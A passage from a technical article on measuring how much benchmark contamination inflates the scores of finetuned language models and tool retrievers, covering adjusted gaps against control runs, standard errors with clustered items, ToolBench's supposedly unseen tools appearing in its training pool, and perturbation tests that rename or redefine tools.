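With exact copies, the raw gap is 33.6 points, and subtracting the control run's 1.4 leaves an adjusted gap of 32.2. The shared gain is 6.6 points and the total lift is 38.8, so about five sixths of the lift came from having seen those exact mysteries. With semantic duplicates, the raw gap is 4.7 points and the adjusted gap is 3.3. The shared gain, which the raw gap does not measure, is 9.9 points, or three quarters of the lift.

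The shared gain from exact copies would be 14.4 points if measured against the base model, more than twice the gain measured against the control run. The difference arises because ordinary finetuning without any mysteries raised the score on the unseen half by 7.8 points.

Before any training, the model's scores on the two random halves differed by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the raw gap after training on semantic duplicates. Chance alone can easily produce such a difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With that spread, the difference between two random halves of 125 mysteries each, with every mystery answered 20 times, has a standard error of 3.8 points. For the other two base models in the experiment, scores on the same halves differed by only 0.1 and 0.4 points, so a split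 that is balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another.

The shared gain of 6.6 points is less certain than the gap. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the semantic-duplicate run against the other two runs, but did not test the exact-copy run against the control. On the same 125 unseen mysteries, a lead of 9.9 points was clearly significant for Qwen3-8B, but a lead of 11.4 was only just significant for Olmo 3 (p = 0.037), so a gain of 6.6 points could be due to chance. The size of the gap also depends on when training stops, as the control run's gap was 5.7 points after five passes and 1.4 after ten.

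### What has to hold

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorisation as the effect that training on an item has on the model's ability to predict that item. Nobody can observe the same model both with and without that training, so they estimate the average effect over groups of items. They prove that the raw gap between seen and unseen items is an unbiased estimate if the training items were chosen at random. A random half of a benchmark meets this condition, but a split by tool or application usually doesn't.

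The adjusted gap is valid even if the seen and unseen groups differ in difficulty, provided that their scores would have changed by the same amount if the model had not trained on the seen items. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The seen items must also not have influenced the reference model. Lesci and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the reference, which corresponds to using the base model here.

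Parallel trends can fail because scores are percentages. Suppose the base model solves 40% of the seen items and 70% of the unseen ones, and finetuning on unrelated data removes half of the failures in each group. The seen score rises 30 points to 70%, and the unseen score rises 15 points to 85%. The adjusted gap against the base model is therefore 15 points, although the model has memorised nothing. A control run would reach the same 70% and 85%, so the adjusted gap against it would be zero.

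A control run also accounts for drift during training. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) planted four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension items in a small model's training data and held out another 200. They compared the gap between the two groups with the gap in a clean run with the same number of training steps and the same data order, and repeated this with five random seeds. Verbatim copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then by copies with shuffled words. An apparent trace from training on the answers alone turned out to be drift in the baseline.

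Chakraborty and colleagues trained two retrievers on 87,599 items each, but only one retriever's data included items about a set of held-out tools. On requests that needed those tools, the retriever that had trained on them had a right tool among its first five suggestions 92.9% of the time, against 87.3% for the other. On an unrelated collection of tools, the two scored within half a point of each other, so the exposure taught the retriever about those tools but little about finding tools in general.

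The measured shared gain is accurate only if the control run is the same in every other respect. If the ordinary examples that Spiesberger and colleagues replaced with copies had taught something useful for solving mysteries, the shared gain would be too small. It also includes both real skill and familiarity with the benchmark, and only a control benchmark can separate the two.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, cancelled out differences in difficulty by training two copies of a model on opposite halves of the instances. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks in SQL and Python, each with four values to choose from. A private list determined which value was right, and nothing in the task gave it away. Copy A trained on the list for one half of the tasks and copy B on the list for the other half. With A₁ for copy A's score on the first half, and so on, the effect of exposure is

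effect = ½ [(A₁ − B₁) + (B₂ − A₂)]

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, depending on the model and the programming language. It still helped by 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the database layout or the function interface, so a memorised answer can still help after the interface changes. The size of these gains depends on the set-up, including how strongly Singh applied the finetuned weights during the test. Both copies trained on the benchmark, so whatever they both learned from it cancels out. Measuring that shared gain takes a third run without any benchmark items.

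All these comparisons group items by what was in the training data. Grouping them by how the model performed produces spurious effects. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model finetuned on leaked GSM8K questions that newly solved 25 of them in their public wording. Its accuracy on fresh versions of the same 25 questions rose by 40 points. Most of this rise came from selecting questions the model had newly solved, since a question that becomes easier in one wording tends to become easier in another.

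Without training records, researchers sometimes sort items by an estimate of how likely the model is to have seen them. *Excess Separability* warns that this estimate probably tracks difficulty, because easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. It proposes measuring each item's difficulty by the share of a panel of uncontaminated models that solves it, then comparing groups of likely seen and likely unseen items with the same mix of difficulty.

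### Patterns and their readings

Most published results lack a control run, so the pattern of scores can usually be explained in more than one way. The table gives scores as percentages. The first three examples come from Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, the fourth from He and colleagues' GenTool test, and the last from Qin and colleagues.

| Pattern | Example | Possible readings | What would help to decide |
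|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | Olmo 3 after ten passes with exact copies: 75.5 seen, 51.2 unseen (control run: 52.5, 51.0) | Memory of the instances; easier seen items | The adjusted gap, here 22.8 points |
| No gap and no gain | Olmo 3 after five passes with semantic duplicates: 58.1 seen, 56.5 unseen (control run: 56.3, 57.4) | No effect; too little training; an effect too small to detect; both groups memorised before finetuning | More passes, more items, a search of the earlier training data |
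| No gap but a large gain | Olmo 3 trained only on exact copies: 87.9 seen, 87.3 unseen (66.0 before) | Real skill; shallow generalisation; copies of unseen items in the training data | A control benchmark and a search for duplicates |
| Gap on tools but not on instances | Llama-3.1-8B with seen tools: 88.6 on seen requests, 91.6 on new ones; with unseen tools: 80.6 on new requests | Reliance on remembered tools; harder unseen tools | The base model's score on each set of tools |
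| Negative gap | ToolLLaMA: 57.0 with trained tools, 61.0 with new ones | Easier unseen items; memorised answers that no longer fit; chance | The base model's gap on the same two groups |

The second row shows that a null result can mislead. After five more passes, the same run led the control run by 11.4 points on the unseen half.

The fourth row is only an approximate example, because repeating a training answer loses points on GenTool's "seen" requests, and that penalty could hide a gap that memorization would otherwise produce.

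There is no score for ToolLLaMA's base model, so another model has to serve as the reference, and the adjusted gap depends heavily on which one is used. Subtracting ChatGPT's gap of −10.5 points from ToolLLaMA's −4 gives an adjusted gap of +6.5. Using GPT-4 instead gives +7.5, and using Text-Davinci-003, which scored almost the same on both groups, gives −3.5. Because even the sign changes with the reference, these results can't show whether ToolLLaMA depended on its training tools.

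### Training items that were easier from the start

Developers often make their training data easier than their test data when they clean it. For ToolBench, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt all 197,479 generated requests and kept only the 126,486 successful solutions (64%). ChatGPT succeeded on 64.8% of the test requests on average, and those weren't filtered this way. The two pools were probably about equally hard at first, and the filter made the training requests easier. A model as capable as ChatGPT would have done much better on the training requests than on the test requests, even without remembering any of them.

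This practice has become normal for agents. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as standard and notes that the makers of SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks, discarded about 61% of their recorded runs this way. For *Marathoner* (2026), a larger model attempted 53,000 tasks through each of three harnesses, and only 25% to 27% of the runs passed the tests and went into the training data. Filtering keeps a model from learning the mistakes in failed runs, but it leaves the training data with an unusually large share of easy tasks. The discarded tasks would make an even worse comparison group because, although they are unseen, they are all tasks that a stronger model failed.

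Figures from Sowietzki and colleagues show the size of the problem. They divided 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into 39 for training and 50 for testing, and ran two models three times on each task. Neither model ever solved 12 of the training tasks or 15 of the test tasks. The researchers removed the 12 from the training set but kept the 15 in the test set. This cut the share of unsolved tasks in the training set from 31% to zero, while the share in the test set stayed at 30%.

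Sowietzki and colleagues trained a small program, rather than a language model, to decide when to consult the stronger model, but their filter on the training data would have the same effect on any score. The stronger model on its own averaged 51.3% on the test. If it solved none of the 15 hardest tasks, it solved about 73% of the other 35. Filtering the test in the same way as the training data would then have raised its score by 22 points without any training. Sowietzki and colleagues point out that the training tasks were easier than the test tasks, and their results don't depend on comparing the two.

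The best solution is to filter the tasks before dividing them, so that both groups are filtered. If it's too late for that, the adjusted gap removes most of the bias, because the control run also scores higher on the filtered tasks.

### Earlier exposure and scores near the ceiling

None of the three quantities includes what the base model had memorised before finetuning, because the control run starts from the same base model. The gap and the shared gain can therefore both be small even if the base model had already memorised the benchmark. For example, ZebraLogic puzzles had leaked into Olmo's RL data, so the 5-point raw gap after training on exact copies was partly a comparison between puzzles that had appeared in two stages of training and puzzles that had appeared in one.

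A model that predates the benchmark would be a cleaner reference, but such models are hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covered 12 models, and for 9 of 11 benchmarks none of them predated the benchmark. A control run is more practical, as long as the result is described as the effect of the finetuning and not of all exposure to the benchmark.

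A seen score near 100% causes a different problem, because more memorisation can't widen the gap. After training on exact copies, Qwen3.5-9B solved 100% of the seen mysteries and 75% of the unseen ones, a raw gap of 25 points. For Qwen3-8B the gap was 33.6 points. Both models solved practically every seen mystery, and the newer model's gap was smaller because it solved more of the unseen ones, which doesn't show that it memorised less. If the control run already solves 95% of the seen items, memory can add at most 5 points, however thoroughly the model has learned the answers. Lesci and colleagues avoid this by measuring the probability the model assigns to an item's text, which can keep rising after the model's answer is correct.

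### How many items a gap needs

If the items are independent, the standard error of the raw gap is

SE = √[S(1 − S)/n + U(1 − U)/m]

where n and m are the numbers of seen and unseen items and the scores are fractions. With 250 items in each group and scores around 50%, this is 4.5 points, so a 95% interval extends 8.8 points either way. A score on tau2-bench's 40 telecom test tasks alone has an interval of 15.5 points either way. Comparing it with the score on the other 74 tasks widens the interval to 19.

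A test would miss a true gap only just larger than the interval about half the time. *Contamination Inflates Scores* sets the smallest reliably detectable effect at 2.8 standard errors, which a test has an 80% chance of detecting. That is a gap of 12.5 points with two groups of 250 items, and about 27 points with the telecom tasks. Detecting a 5-point gap would take almost 1,600 items in each group. Shihab and colleagues similarly argue that a failed search for contamination means little unless the researcher states how large an effect the test could have found.

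The adjusted gap combines four scores. If these were independent, its interval with two groups of 250 items would be ±12.4 points. But both models answer the same items and tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, so Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the two models on each item. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval is ±8.8 points, the same as for the raw gap. With a higher correlation, the adjusted gap is more precise than the raw gap.

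Asking each question several times also helps, but only up to a point. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, six answers per question reduce the variance by five ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so twenty answers to each of 125 mysteries can't be treated as 2,500 independent results.

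These formulas rely on the normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against for small benchmarks. The approximation fails most obviously when scores are near 100%. If a model solves all 40 telecom tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 95% would solve all 40 about one time in eight.

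### Requests that share a tool

Test items are often not independent. If a model misreads the description of a currency tool, it will probably fail most of the requests that need that tool. Ten requests that need the same tool therefore provide much less information than ten that each need a different one.

The usual correction is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of requests per tool. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much more alike the results for one tool are than results for different tools. It is 1 if a model always passes or fails all of a tool's requests together, and about 0 if sharing a tool makes no difference. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the number of independent requests that would be equally informative.

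Suppose a test has 25 seen and 25 unseen tools, with ten requests per tool, so each group has 250 requests. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and each group gives only as much information as about 68 independent requests. The table shows the 95% interval for the raw gap, in plus or minus percentage points, when scores are around 50%.

| ρ | 125 tools per group, 2 requests each | 25 tools per group, 10 requests each |
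|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.035 | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| 0.74 | 11.6 | 24.3 |

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured a ρ of roughly 0.035 for programming tasks from the same repository and 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from the same template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from only 10 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 100 templates. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance questions generated from rules, ρ is about 0.9 within each rule, and all the questions together are worth about 130 independent ones. Tool-use benchmarks whose requests a language model generated from tool descriptions could fall anywhere in this range, so ρ has to be estimated for each benchmark.

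The correction matters most when the split is by tool. If the seen and unseen requests use the same 25 tools, a hard tool lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels in the gap. With ten seen and ten unseen requests per tool and a ρ of 0.3, the interval would be about 7.3 points instead of 16.9. The same number of requests can therefore measure a gap between instances much more precisely than a gap between tools. When the split is by tool, adding tools narrows the interval much more than adding requests per tool. Chakraborty and colleagues' 309 held-out requests cover 172 tools, fewer than two requests per tool on average, and their 5.6-point difference has an interval of 3.2 to 8.2 points after clustering by tool.

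Clustering usually affects the adjusted gap less, because the difficulty that a tool poses for both models is subtracted out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects. The median was 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the difference between those two models was concentrated in a few subjects. Finetuning could easily improve scores a lot on some tools and not at all on others, so it isn't safe to assume that the effect of clustering cancels.

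Standard methods estimate the clustering from the test results, and they need more than a few clusters. In Qiu's experiments, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. Intervals from resampling whole repositories contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. AppWorld's challenge test can show how well a model performs on Amazon and Gmail, but its 417 tasks provide very little evidence of how much performance would differ on a third new application.

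Qiu estimates ρ from other data and widens the interval accordingly. On the mathematics problems and programming tasks, this brought the coverage of the intervals for single-attempt success rates close to the intended 95%, even when all the programming tasks came from one repository. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the typical loss of precision within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories. Tool-use researchers could do the same if benchmark entrants published their results for each task as well as the total.

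## Whether ToolBench's "unseen" test groups were unseen

ToolBench has test groups for new tools and new categories, but scores on them measure performance on unfamiliar tools only if the training data lacks those tools. Chakraborty and colleagues checked ToolBench's instruction pool, the almost 200,000 generated requests from which its training data comes, and found that it contains the supposedly new tools and even the test requests. Their audit mainly concerns tool retrievers, which developers often train directly on the pool.

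### What a tool retriever does

The descriptions of thousands of tools would not fit in an agent's prompt, so a tool retriever draws up a shortlist for each request, and the language model chooses from it. Qin and colleagues built ToolBench's retriever from BERT. It converts the request and each function's documentation into embeddings and ranks the functions by their embeddings' similarity to the request's. Its training examples pair a request with the functions that ChatGPT marked as relevant and a few that it did not. Training moves the request's embedding closer to those of the relevant functions and away from those of the others.

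A language model can't choose the right tool if the retriever leaves it out. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 tools shortlisted by a general-purpose text retriever. GPT-3.5 completed 50.6% of ToolBench's single-tool requests, 11.4 percentage points less than with the tools that ToolBench supplies. Retrievers are usually measured by recall@5, which Chakraborty and colleagues define in their main experiments as the share of requests for which the first five suggestions include at least one correct tool.

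### The test requests in the pool

Qin and colleagues created the pool by showing ChatGPT the documentation of a few functions at a time and having it write requests that would need them. StableToolBench later selected 765 of ToolBench's test requests that language models judged solvable. Chakraborty and colleagues dropped 36 of these because their tools were junk entries, such as ones with no description. They found all of the other 729 in the pool word for word, ignoring only differences in capitalization and spacing.

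ToolBench's script for preparing the retriever's training data excludes only the test requests whose identification numbers the user supplies. The documented example uses the single-tool part of the pool and supplies only the numbers of the single-tool test requests for familiar tools. This leaves 314 of the 765 test requests in the training data. Three are duplicates from the familiar-tool group. The other 311 are 158 requests for new tools and 153 for new categories, which is every request in those two groups according to the counts in *StableToolBench* (2024). Anyone who followed the example therefore trained the retriever on all the single-tool requests meant to test unfamiliar tools.

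### Why removing the test requests is not enough

The two single-tool "unseen" groups have 172 correct tools between them, and the pool contains other requests for every one of those tools. If the wave-height tool `sea_state` is meant to be new, for example, deleting the test request "How high are the waves off Bergen tonight?" from the pool isn't enough when the pool also contains "Is the sea calm near Cork this evening?" with `sea_state` marked as the correct tool. A retriever trained on the Cork request has already learned from an example of when to use `sea_state`, so the tool is no longer new to it.

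Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple classifier. They removed 745 exact copies of test requests from the pool, along with 1,171 near copies (requests with an embedding similarity of at least 0.95 to a test request). They then trained the classifier on 25,000 of the remaining items. It learns which words go with which tool, giving more weight to rarer words, and doesn't use the tools' descriptions.

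The classifier picked a correct tool for 81.7% of the 729 test requests, 23 percentage points more than the best system that used a language model to choose tools. It scored about 83% in each of the single-tool groups, including the two "unseen" ones, where no language-model system did better than about 65%. The classifier can only choose tools that appear in its training data, so it could score highly on "unseen" tools only because the training pool had labelled examples of them.

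The filter had missed some paraphrases of test requests, but they explain little of this result. When Chakraborty and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.90, which removed 11,800 items in all, the classifier still scored 77.4%. It probably succeeded mainly because ChatGPT wrote all the requests from the tools' documentation, so requests for the same tool tend to use the same words.

In *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of requests rather than the tools. They finetuned language models to name the right tool from memory, and counted a request as a success if that tool was among a model's first 50 answers. The models succeeded on 90% to 96% of ToolBench's single-tool requests, but on only 27% to 44% of a set of shorter requests phrased more like a real user's. All the tools were familiar to the models, so a ToolBench score can be a poor guide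 to everyday use even when none of the tools are new.

Chakraborty and colleagues built STUN-Bench, which uses two rules to hold out the 172 tools so that they are new to a retriever. The label rule removes a pool item if any of its correct tools is held out. It removed 20,289 items, and it would remove the Cork request if `sea_state` were one of the 172. The mention rule removes an item if a held-out tool's name appears in the request or its attached information, even if another tool is the correct one. It removed another 83,114 items, leaving 90,704, less than half of the pool. The 729 test requests stay the same. Of these, 309 need only held-out tools, 340 need none and 80 need a mixture.

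### Retraining without the held-out tools

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how much the "unseen" scores depended on these tools being in the training data. They retrained ToolBench's retriever three times on each of three versions of its data, and scored it with ToolBench's official retrieval test. The table shows average recall@5 in per cent.

| Training data | Request–tool pairs | "Unseen" tools | "Unseen" categories |
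|---|---|---|---|
| All the released data | 197,873 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Held-out tools removed | 175,637 | 33.0 | 30.7 |
| Random sample of about the same size | about 176,600 | 70.5 | 82.7 |

Removing the held-out tools from the training data cut recall by more than half. It also made the data 11% smaller and training correspondingly shorter, which could have weakened the retriever in general. But recall did not fall when the retriever was trained on the equally small random sample, so this doesn't explain the drop. Removing the held-out tools also didn't lower recall on requests for familiar tools (73.9%, against 72.1% with all the data).

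This experiment doesn't separate knowing a tool from remembering a test request. The released training data includes nearly all of the single-tool pool, including test requests, so removing a held-out tool's items also removes its test requests. A second experiment comes closer. Chakraborty and colleagues finetuned BGE, a general-purpose text retriever, on different parts of the pool. They tested it on the 309 requests for held-out tools and on a collection of 5,140 tools that doesn't derive from ToolBench. The table again shows recall@5 in per cent.

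| Training data | Items | Held-out tools | Independent collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.4 | 18.1 |
| STUN-Bench's pool, without the held-out tools | 90,704 | 87.8 | 21.9 |
| Random sample, without copies of test requests | 90,704 | 93.0 | 22.1 |
| Random sample, including copies of test requests | 90,704 | 94.4 | 21.8 |
| The whole pool | 196,023 | 96.2 | 21.8 |

Training on requests for other tools raised recall on the held-out tools by 11 points, so some of what the retriever learned carried over to new tools. Including the held-out tools in the training data, but not the test requests, added another 5.2 points. Including the test requests as well added only 1.4 more. This last gain may have been small because that sample contained only 353 of the pool's 745 exact copies and the retriever went through the data once.

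The comparison behind the 5.2-point gain isn't quite fair, because the retriever that saw the held-out tools also had about 8% more training steps. In the stricter comparison from the previous section, both retrievers had exactly 1,051 training steps and the filter for near copies was tighter. There, the advantage on the held-out tools was 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2), but it did not extend to the independent collection. With the tighter filter, adding the test requests added only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

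So removing every copy of a test request would have left most of this inflation in place. The experiment doesn't show whether the inflation came from items that label a held-out tool as correct or from items that only mention it, because both kinds were always removed together.

The drop was much larger in the first experiment, at 37 to 47 points, partly because the data there included the test requests. The starting models also differ. BGE could already find three quarters of the held-out tools without any training on tools, and a retriever that starts out weaker presumably depends more on having seen the particular tool.

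ToolBench's released retriever does very well on ToolBench but very badly on the independent collection. It found a correct tool for 97.4% of the requests for STUN-Bench's held-out tools, all of which had been in its training data. On the independent collection it scored 0.5%, compared with 18.1% for untrained BGE and 0.1% for chance. Chakraborty and colleagues could not tell whether the retriever had memorised ToolBench's tools or the independent collection's descriptions were too different from those it trained on.

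### Earlier exclusions

Two other research teams had made their own training splits without the test tools. *ToolRerank* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed tools and whole categories from ToolBench's training data, so that the functions needed in three of ToolBench's six test groups were absent from training. It measured the share of correct functions among the first five suggestions.

| Retriever | Familiar tools | New tools | Difference |
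|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ToolBench | 86.3 | 64.0 | 22.3 |
| BM25, which matches words and needs no training | 42.7 | 51.7 | −9.0 |

BM25 did better on the new tools than on the familiar ones, so the requests for new tools were probably easier to match. Adjusting for this widens the trained retriever's gap from 22.3 points to 31.3. The exact figure deserves little weight because BM25 is a different method, not the same retriever before training. But the raw gap probably understates how much the trained retriever relied on familiar tools. The trained retriever still found more of the new tools than BM25 did.

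Zheng and colleagues used this difference to improve retrieval. Their system, ToolRerank, passes the shortlist to a second, slower model that reads each request and description together. That model worked best with 10 candidates when the tools were familiar and with 30 or 50 when they were new, because the first retriever had often ranked the correct new tool low. ToolRerank therefore considers familiar tools only down to rank 10 but new ones down to rank 50. It also adds a step that accounts for which functions belong to the same tool. Its recall was 89.6% on familiar tools and 78.7% on new ones.

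Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoSemB*, varied the share of new tools instead. They trained a BERT retriever on ToolBench requests that need several tools from the same collection. Its accuracy fell by 4.6%, 13.8% and 21.7% relative to its original level when 10%, 20% and 30% of the tools were new. For example, given a request for alcohol-free cocktails, it suggested a general recipe tool instead of the right one, The Cocktail DB, which was absent from the training data. A control with a training set of the same size would be useful here too, because holding out more tools also leaves less training data.

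### A conclusion that reversed

A poor method can also look good when tools labeled unseen had in fact been seen. Suppose several companies share records of past requests to help their agents choose tools. A weather tool has hundreds of records, while an air-quality tool added last week has only its description. A user asks how bad the smog in Delhi is today. The stored weather questions are closer in wording to this question than the air-quality tool's description is, so they can fill the whole shortlist, and the right tool never reaches the language model. Chakraborty and colleagues call this crowding.

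They simulated five such companies, each with 5,000 items from the pool. A general-purpose retriever shortlisted five tools, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose one. Neither model was finetuned for the task, so a "seen" tool here is one with stored requests that the retriever can search. The table shows the percentage of the time that the system chose a correct tool.

| Source of the stored requests | Test requests | Descriptions only | Descriptions and shared records |
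|---|---|---|---|
| Pool that includes every test tool | All 729 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| STUN-Bench's pool | All 729 | 52.8 | 42.2 |
| STUN-Bench's pool | The 309 that need only held-out tools | 53.4 | 27.8 |
| STUN-Bench's pool | The other 420 | 52.4 | 52.8 |

Sharing records seemed to raise the score by 6 points when every test tool was in the pool. When the 172 tools were held out, it lowered the score by 11 points, and the entire drop came from requests for those tools. A company that trusted the first result would have adopted a system that often fails to find its newest tools.

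In the same set-up, STUN-Bench's label rule mattered and its mention rule made almost no difference, even though the mention rule removed four times as many items. With the shared records, recall@5 on the held-out tools was 33.3% with both rules applied and 32.1% with the label rule alone. With the mention rule alone it was 77.5%, because the records still included requests labelled with the tools under test.

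The first result also depended on paraphrases of test requests. With the tighter filter for near copies, and every test tool still in the pool, the shared records scored 48.0% in a single run, below the descriptions alone. A simpler version that did not merge similar records scored 53.2% over three runs, about the same as the descriptions alone. In this case, removing near copies more thoroughly would have been enough to cast doubt on the method, but not to show that the harm occurs on new tools.

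Crowding also depends heavily on the retriever. With the BGE retriever trained on STUN-Bench's pool, adding the records lowered accuracy on the held-out tools only from 68.7% to 66.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Reserving three of the five shortlist places for tools found by their descriptions solved most of the problem for the general-purpose retriever. Its accuracy was then 52.0% on the held-out tools and 55.3% on the other requests.

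### How far the pool has spread

Other training sets include data from the pool. Shi and colleagues built ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,615 retrieval tasks with about 43,000 tools, and found that retrievers that did well on ordinary documents did badly on tools. To improve these retrievers, Shi and colleagues released a training set of more than 200,000 examples drawn from ToolACE, APIGen and ToolBench. Chakraborty and colleagues found that this training set contained 532 of StableToolBench's 729 test requests word for word.

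Shi and colleagues report that retrievers trained on this set raised the share of requests that language models completed by 10% to 20%. They measured this on ToolBench, so at least part of the gain may come from familiarity with its tools and requests. Most of ToolRet's own test tasks come from other sources. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues' independent collection uses 32 of ToolRet's test sets that have no connection to ToolBench. Only 4 of the 5,664 requests in those sets were near copies of anything in the pool.

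Chakraborty and colleagues also looked at sixteen published methods that learn from ToolBench's data and are tested on ToolBench or StableToolBench. Two papers state that they excluded the test requests, and two others, ToolRerank and LoSemB, state that they excluded the test tools. A few more used their own splits. The rest either do not report whether they excluded test requests or tools, or had no group of unseen tools to exclude.

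Developers may have excluded test data even if their paper doesn't say so. The paper on Tool-MVR, a finetuning method from 2025, mentions no exclusion, but its code drops the test requests of all six groups by their identification numbers, though not the test tools. Tool-MVR scored 86.7% on "unseen" tools, 83.0% on "unseen" categories and 83.4% on familiar tools. These scores may not show that it copes equally well with new tools, because its source data had labelled requests for all the tools in the two "unseen" groups. It is unknown how many of those requests passed the later quality filter, because only three examples of each training set are public.

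### What the audit does not settle

The audit doesn't test ToolLLaMA's main results, in which it did about as well with new tools as with familiar ones. Qin and colleagues gave ToolLLaMA the correct tools for each request in that experiment, so the retriever wasn't used. ToolLLaMA's finetuning data could still contain the test tools, since it comes from the same pool. The script that prepares the released training file can't show how the training and test data were split, because the file was already split and the script has no option for excluding test requests. The obvious next step would be to search the training file for the 172 tools.

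Better retrieval also doesn't always help a model complete more requests. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the trained retriever found 75.2% of the correct functions over all six groups, while BM25 found 47.2%. Yet ToolLLaMA completed 57.2% of requests with the trained retriever's suggestions and 58.8% with BM25's. An inflated recall score may therefore have little effect on the final ToolBench score, at least for a model like ToolLLaMA. In Shi and colleagues' test, poor retrieval hurt GPT-3.5 far more.

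Chakraborty and colleagues' retrained versions of ToolBench's retriever also score well below the released one. When trained on all the data, theirs reached 69.6% on the "unseen" tools, compared with 95.3% for the released retriever. The gap is just as large for familiar tools (72.1% against 98.1%), so exposure to the test tools can't explain it, and the researchers did not find the cause. The experiment shows that this kind of retriever depends on having seen the tools, but we can't use it to calculate a corrected score for the released version.

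Many of the answers that count as correct are doubtful too. Two annotators checked 50 of the 309 requests for held-out tools. In one case the tool marked as correct could not serve the request at all, and in 23 others it covered only part of the request or another tool would have done at least as well. Absolute scores on these requests are therefore probably too low for every system. The comparison between systems still holds, since leaving out all 24 requests reduced the loss from crowding only slightly, from 25.6 to 24.8 points.

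## Whether finetuned models learn what tools do or memorise names and formats

Searching the training data, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for ToolBench, shows which tools a model has seen but not whether it relies on their descriptions or calls them from memory. The calls look the same in both cases unless the tools or their descriptions change.

In a perturbation test, researchers make that change deliberately, altering one surface feature of the tools while keeping the task the same. For example, they might rename `get_forecast` to `Tool_a2fb` and leave its description unchanged. A model that uses the description can still call the tool, while one that has memorised the name will try to call a tool that no longer exists. A drop in the score shows that the model relied on the altered feature, though it may have done so before finetuning too.

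### A map service with altered tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a simulated map service with 12 tools and data on places in Beijing. One tool returns a place's coordinates given its name, another returns a phone number given coordinates, and others calculate distances or ticket prices. Each task takes one to six calls. The test uses different places from training, and all the places have random strings for names, so a model can't answer from memory. The tools stay the same, so the ordinary test score measures performance on new requests for familiar tools.

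Lv and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 training tasks, once with SFT and once with RL, and tested both versions on 880 tasks. Then they altered the tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of the model's original accuracy that remained. For the three changes to names, they altered one of three tools at a time, and the figures are averages.

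| Change | Before finetuning | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Key for a call's arguments renamed from "args" to "arguments" | 31.8 (109%) | 81.6 (99%) | 92.4 (101%) |
| Tools return looser text instead of JSON | 29.3 (100%) | 82.2 (100%) | 90.5 (99%) |
| Tool name replaced with a synonym | 27.2 (93%) | 78.5 (95%) | 90.3 (99%) |
| Tool name replaced with a random string | 22.4 (76%) | 65.2 (79%) | 86.0 (94%) |
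| Familiar name kept, but its description rules out the old use | 20.8 (71%) | 49.8 (61%) | 68.7 (75%) |
| Adult ticket discount changed in the description | 28.0 (95%) | 68.9 (84%) | 92.3 (101%) |
| Tools, requests and outputs moved to a medical setting | 26.8 (91%) | 59.2 (72%) | 87.8 (96%) |
| Order of dependent lookups reversed | 20.2 (69%) | 39.7 (48%) | 43.6 (48%) |

The first two changes did no harm, but they were very small. The looser output, for instance, reads `location is 116.35,40.22`. Larger format differences can do serious harm. *STAR* (2026) reports that SFT collapsed on ACEBench because the benchmark's call syntax was different.

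In the test with a familiar name, `get_adult_cost_by_name` is still available, but its description now covers only service fees. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, calculates ticket prices instead. With this pair of tools, the SFT model's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%. Only 34% of the dataset's tasks concern prices, so unless the test set has a higher share, the new description must also have disrupted tasks unrelated to tickets.

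Changing the discount is a simpler test of whether a model follows the description. In training, the tool returned half the adult price, and in the test it returned a tenth. In one example, the tool returned 18.8, so the full price was 188. The SFT model wrote out the correct division, 18.8 / 0.1, but gave the result as 94, which is the answer for a discount factor of 0.2. The training tools used that factor for children's tickets.

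Reversing the lookups lowered scores the most. In training, a model given a place's name must look up its coordinates before it can get the phone number. In the test, it can get the phone number directly from the name, and the other lookups are also reversed. Both finetuned models lost more than 40 points and often behaved as if the old order still applied. This test also introduces new tool names, but the RL model handled random names well, so the order probably accounts for most of its loss.

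Lv and colleagues also replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both models. The same patterns appeared, so they don't depend on the simulated tool's outputs.

### What an untrained model loses

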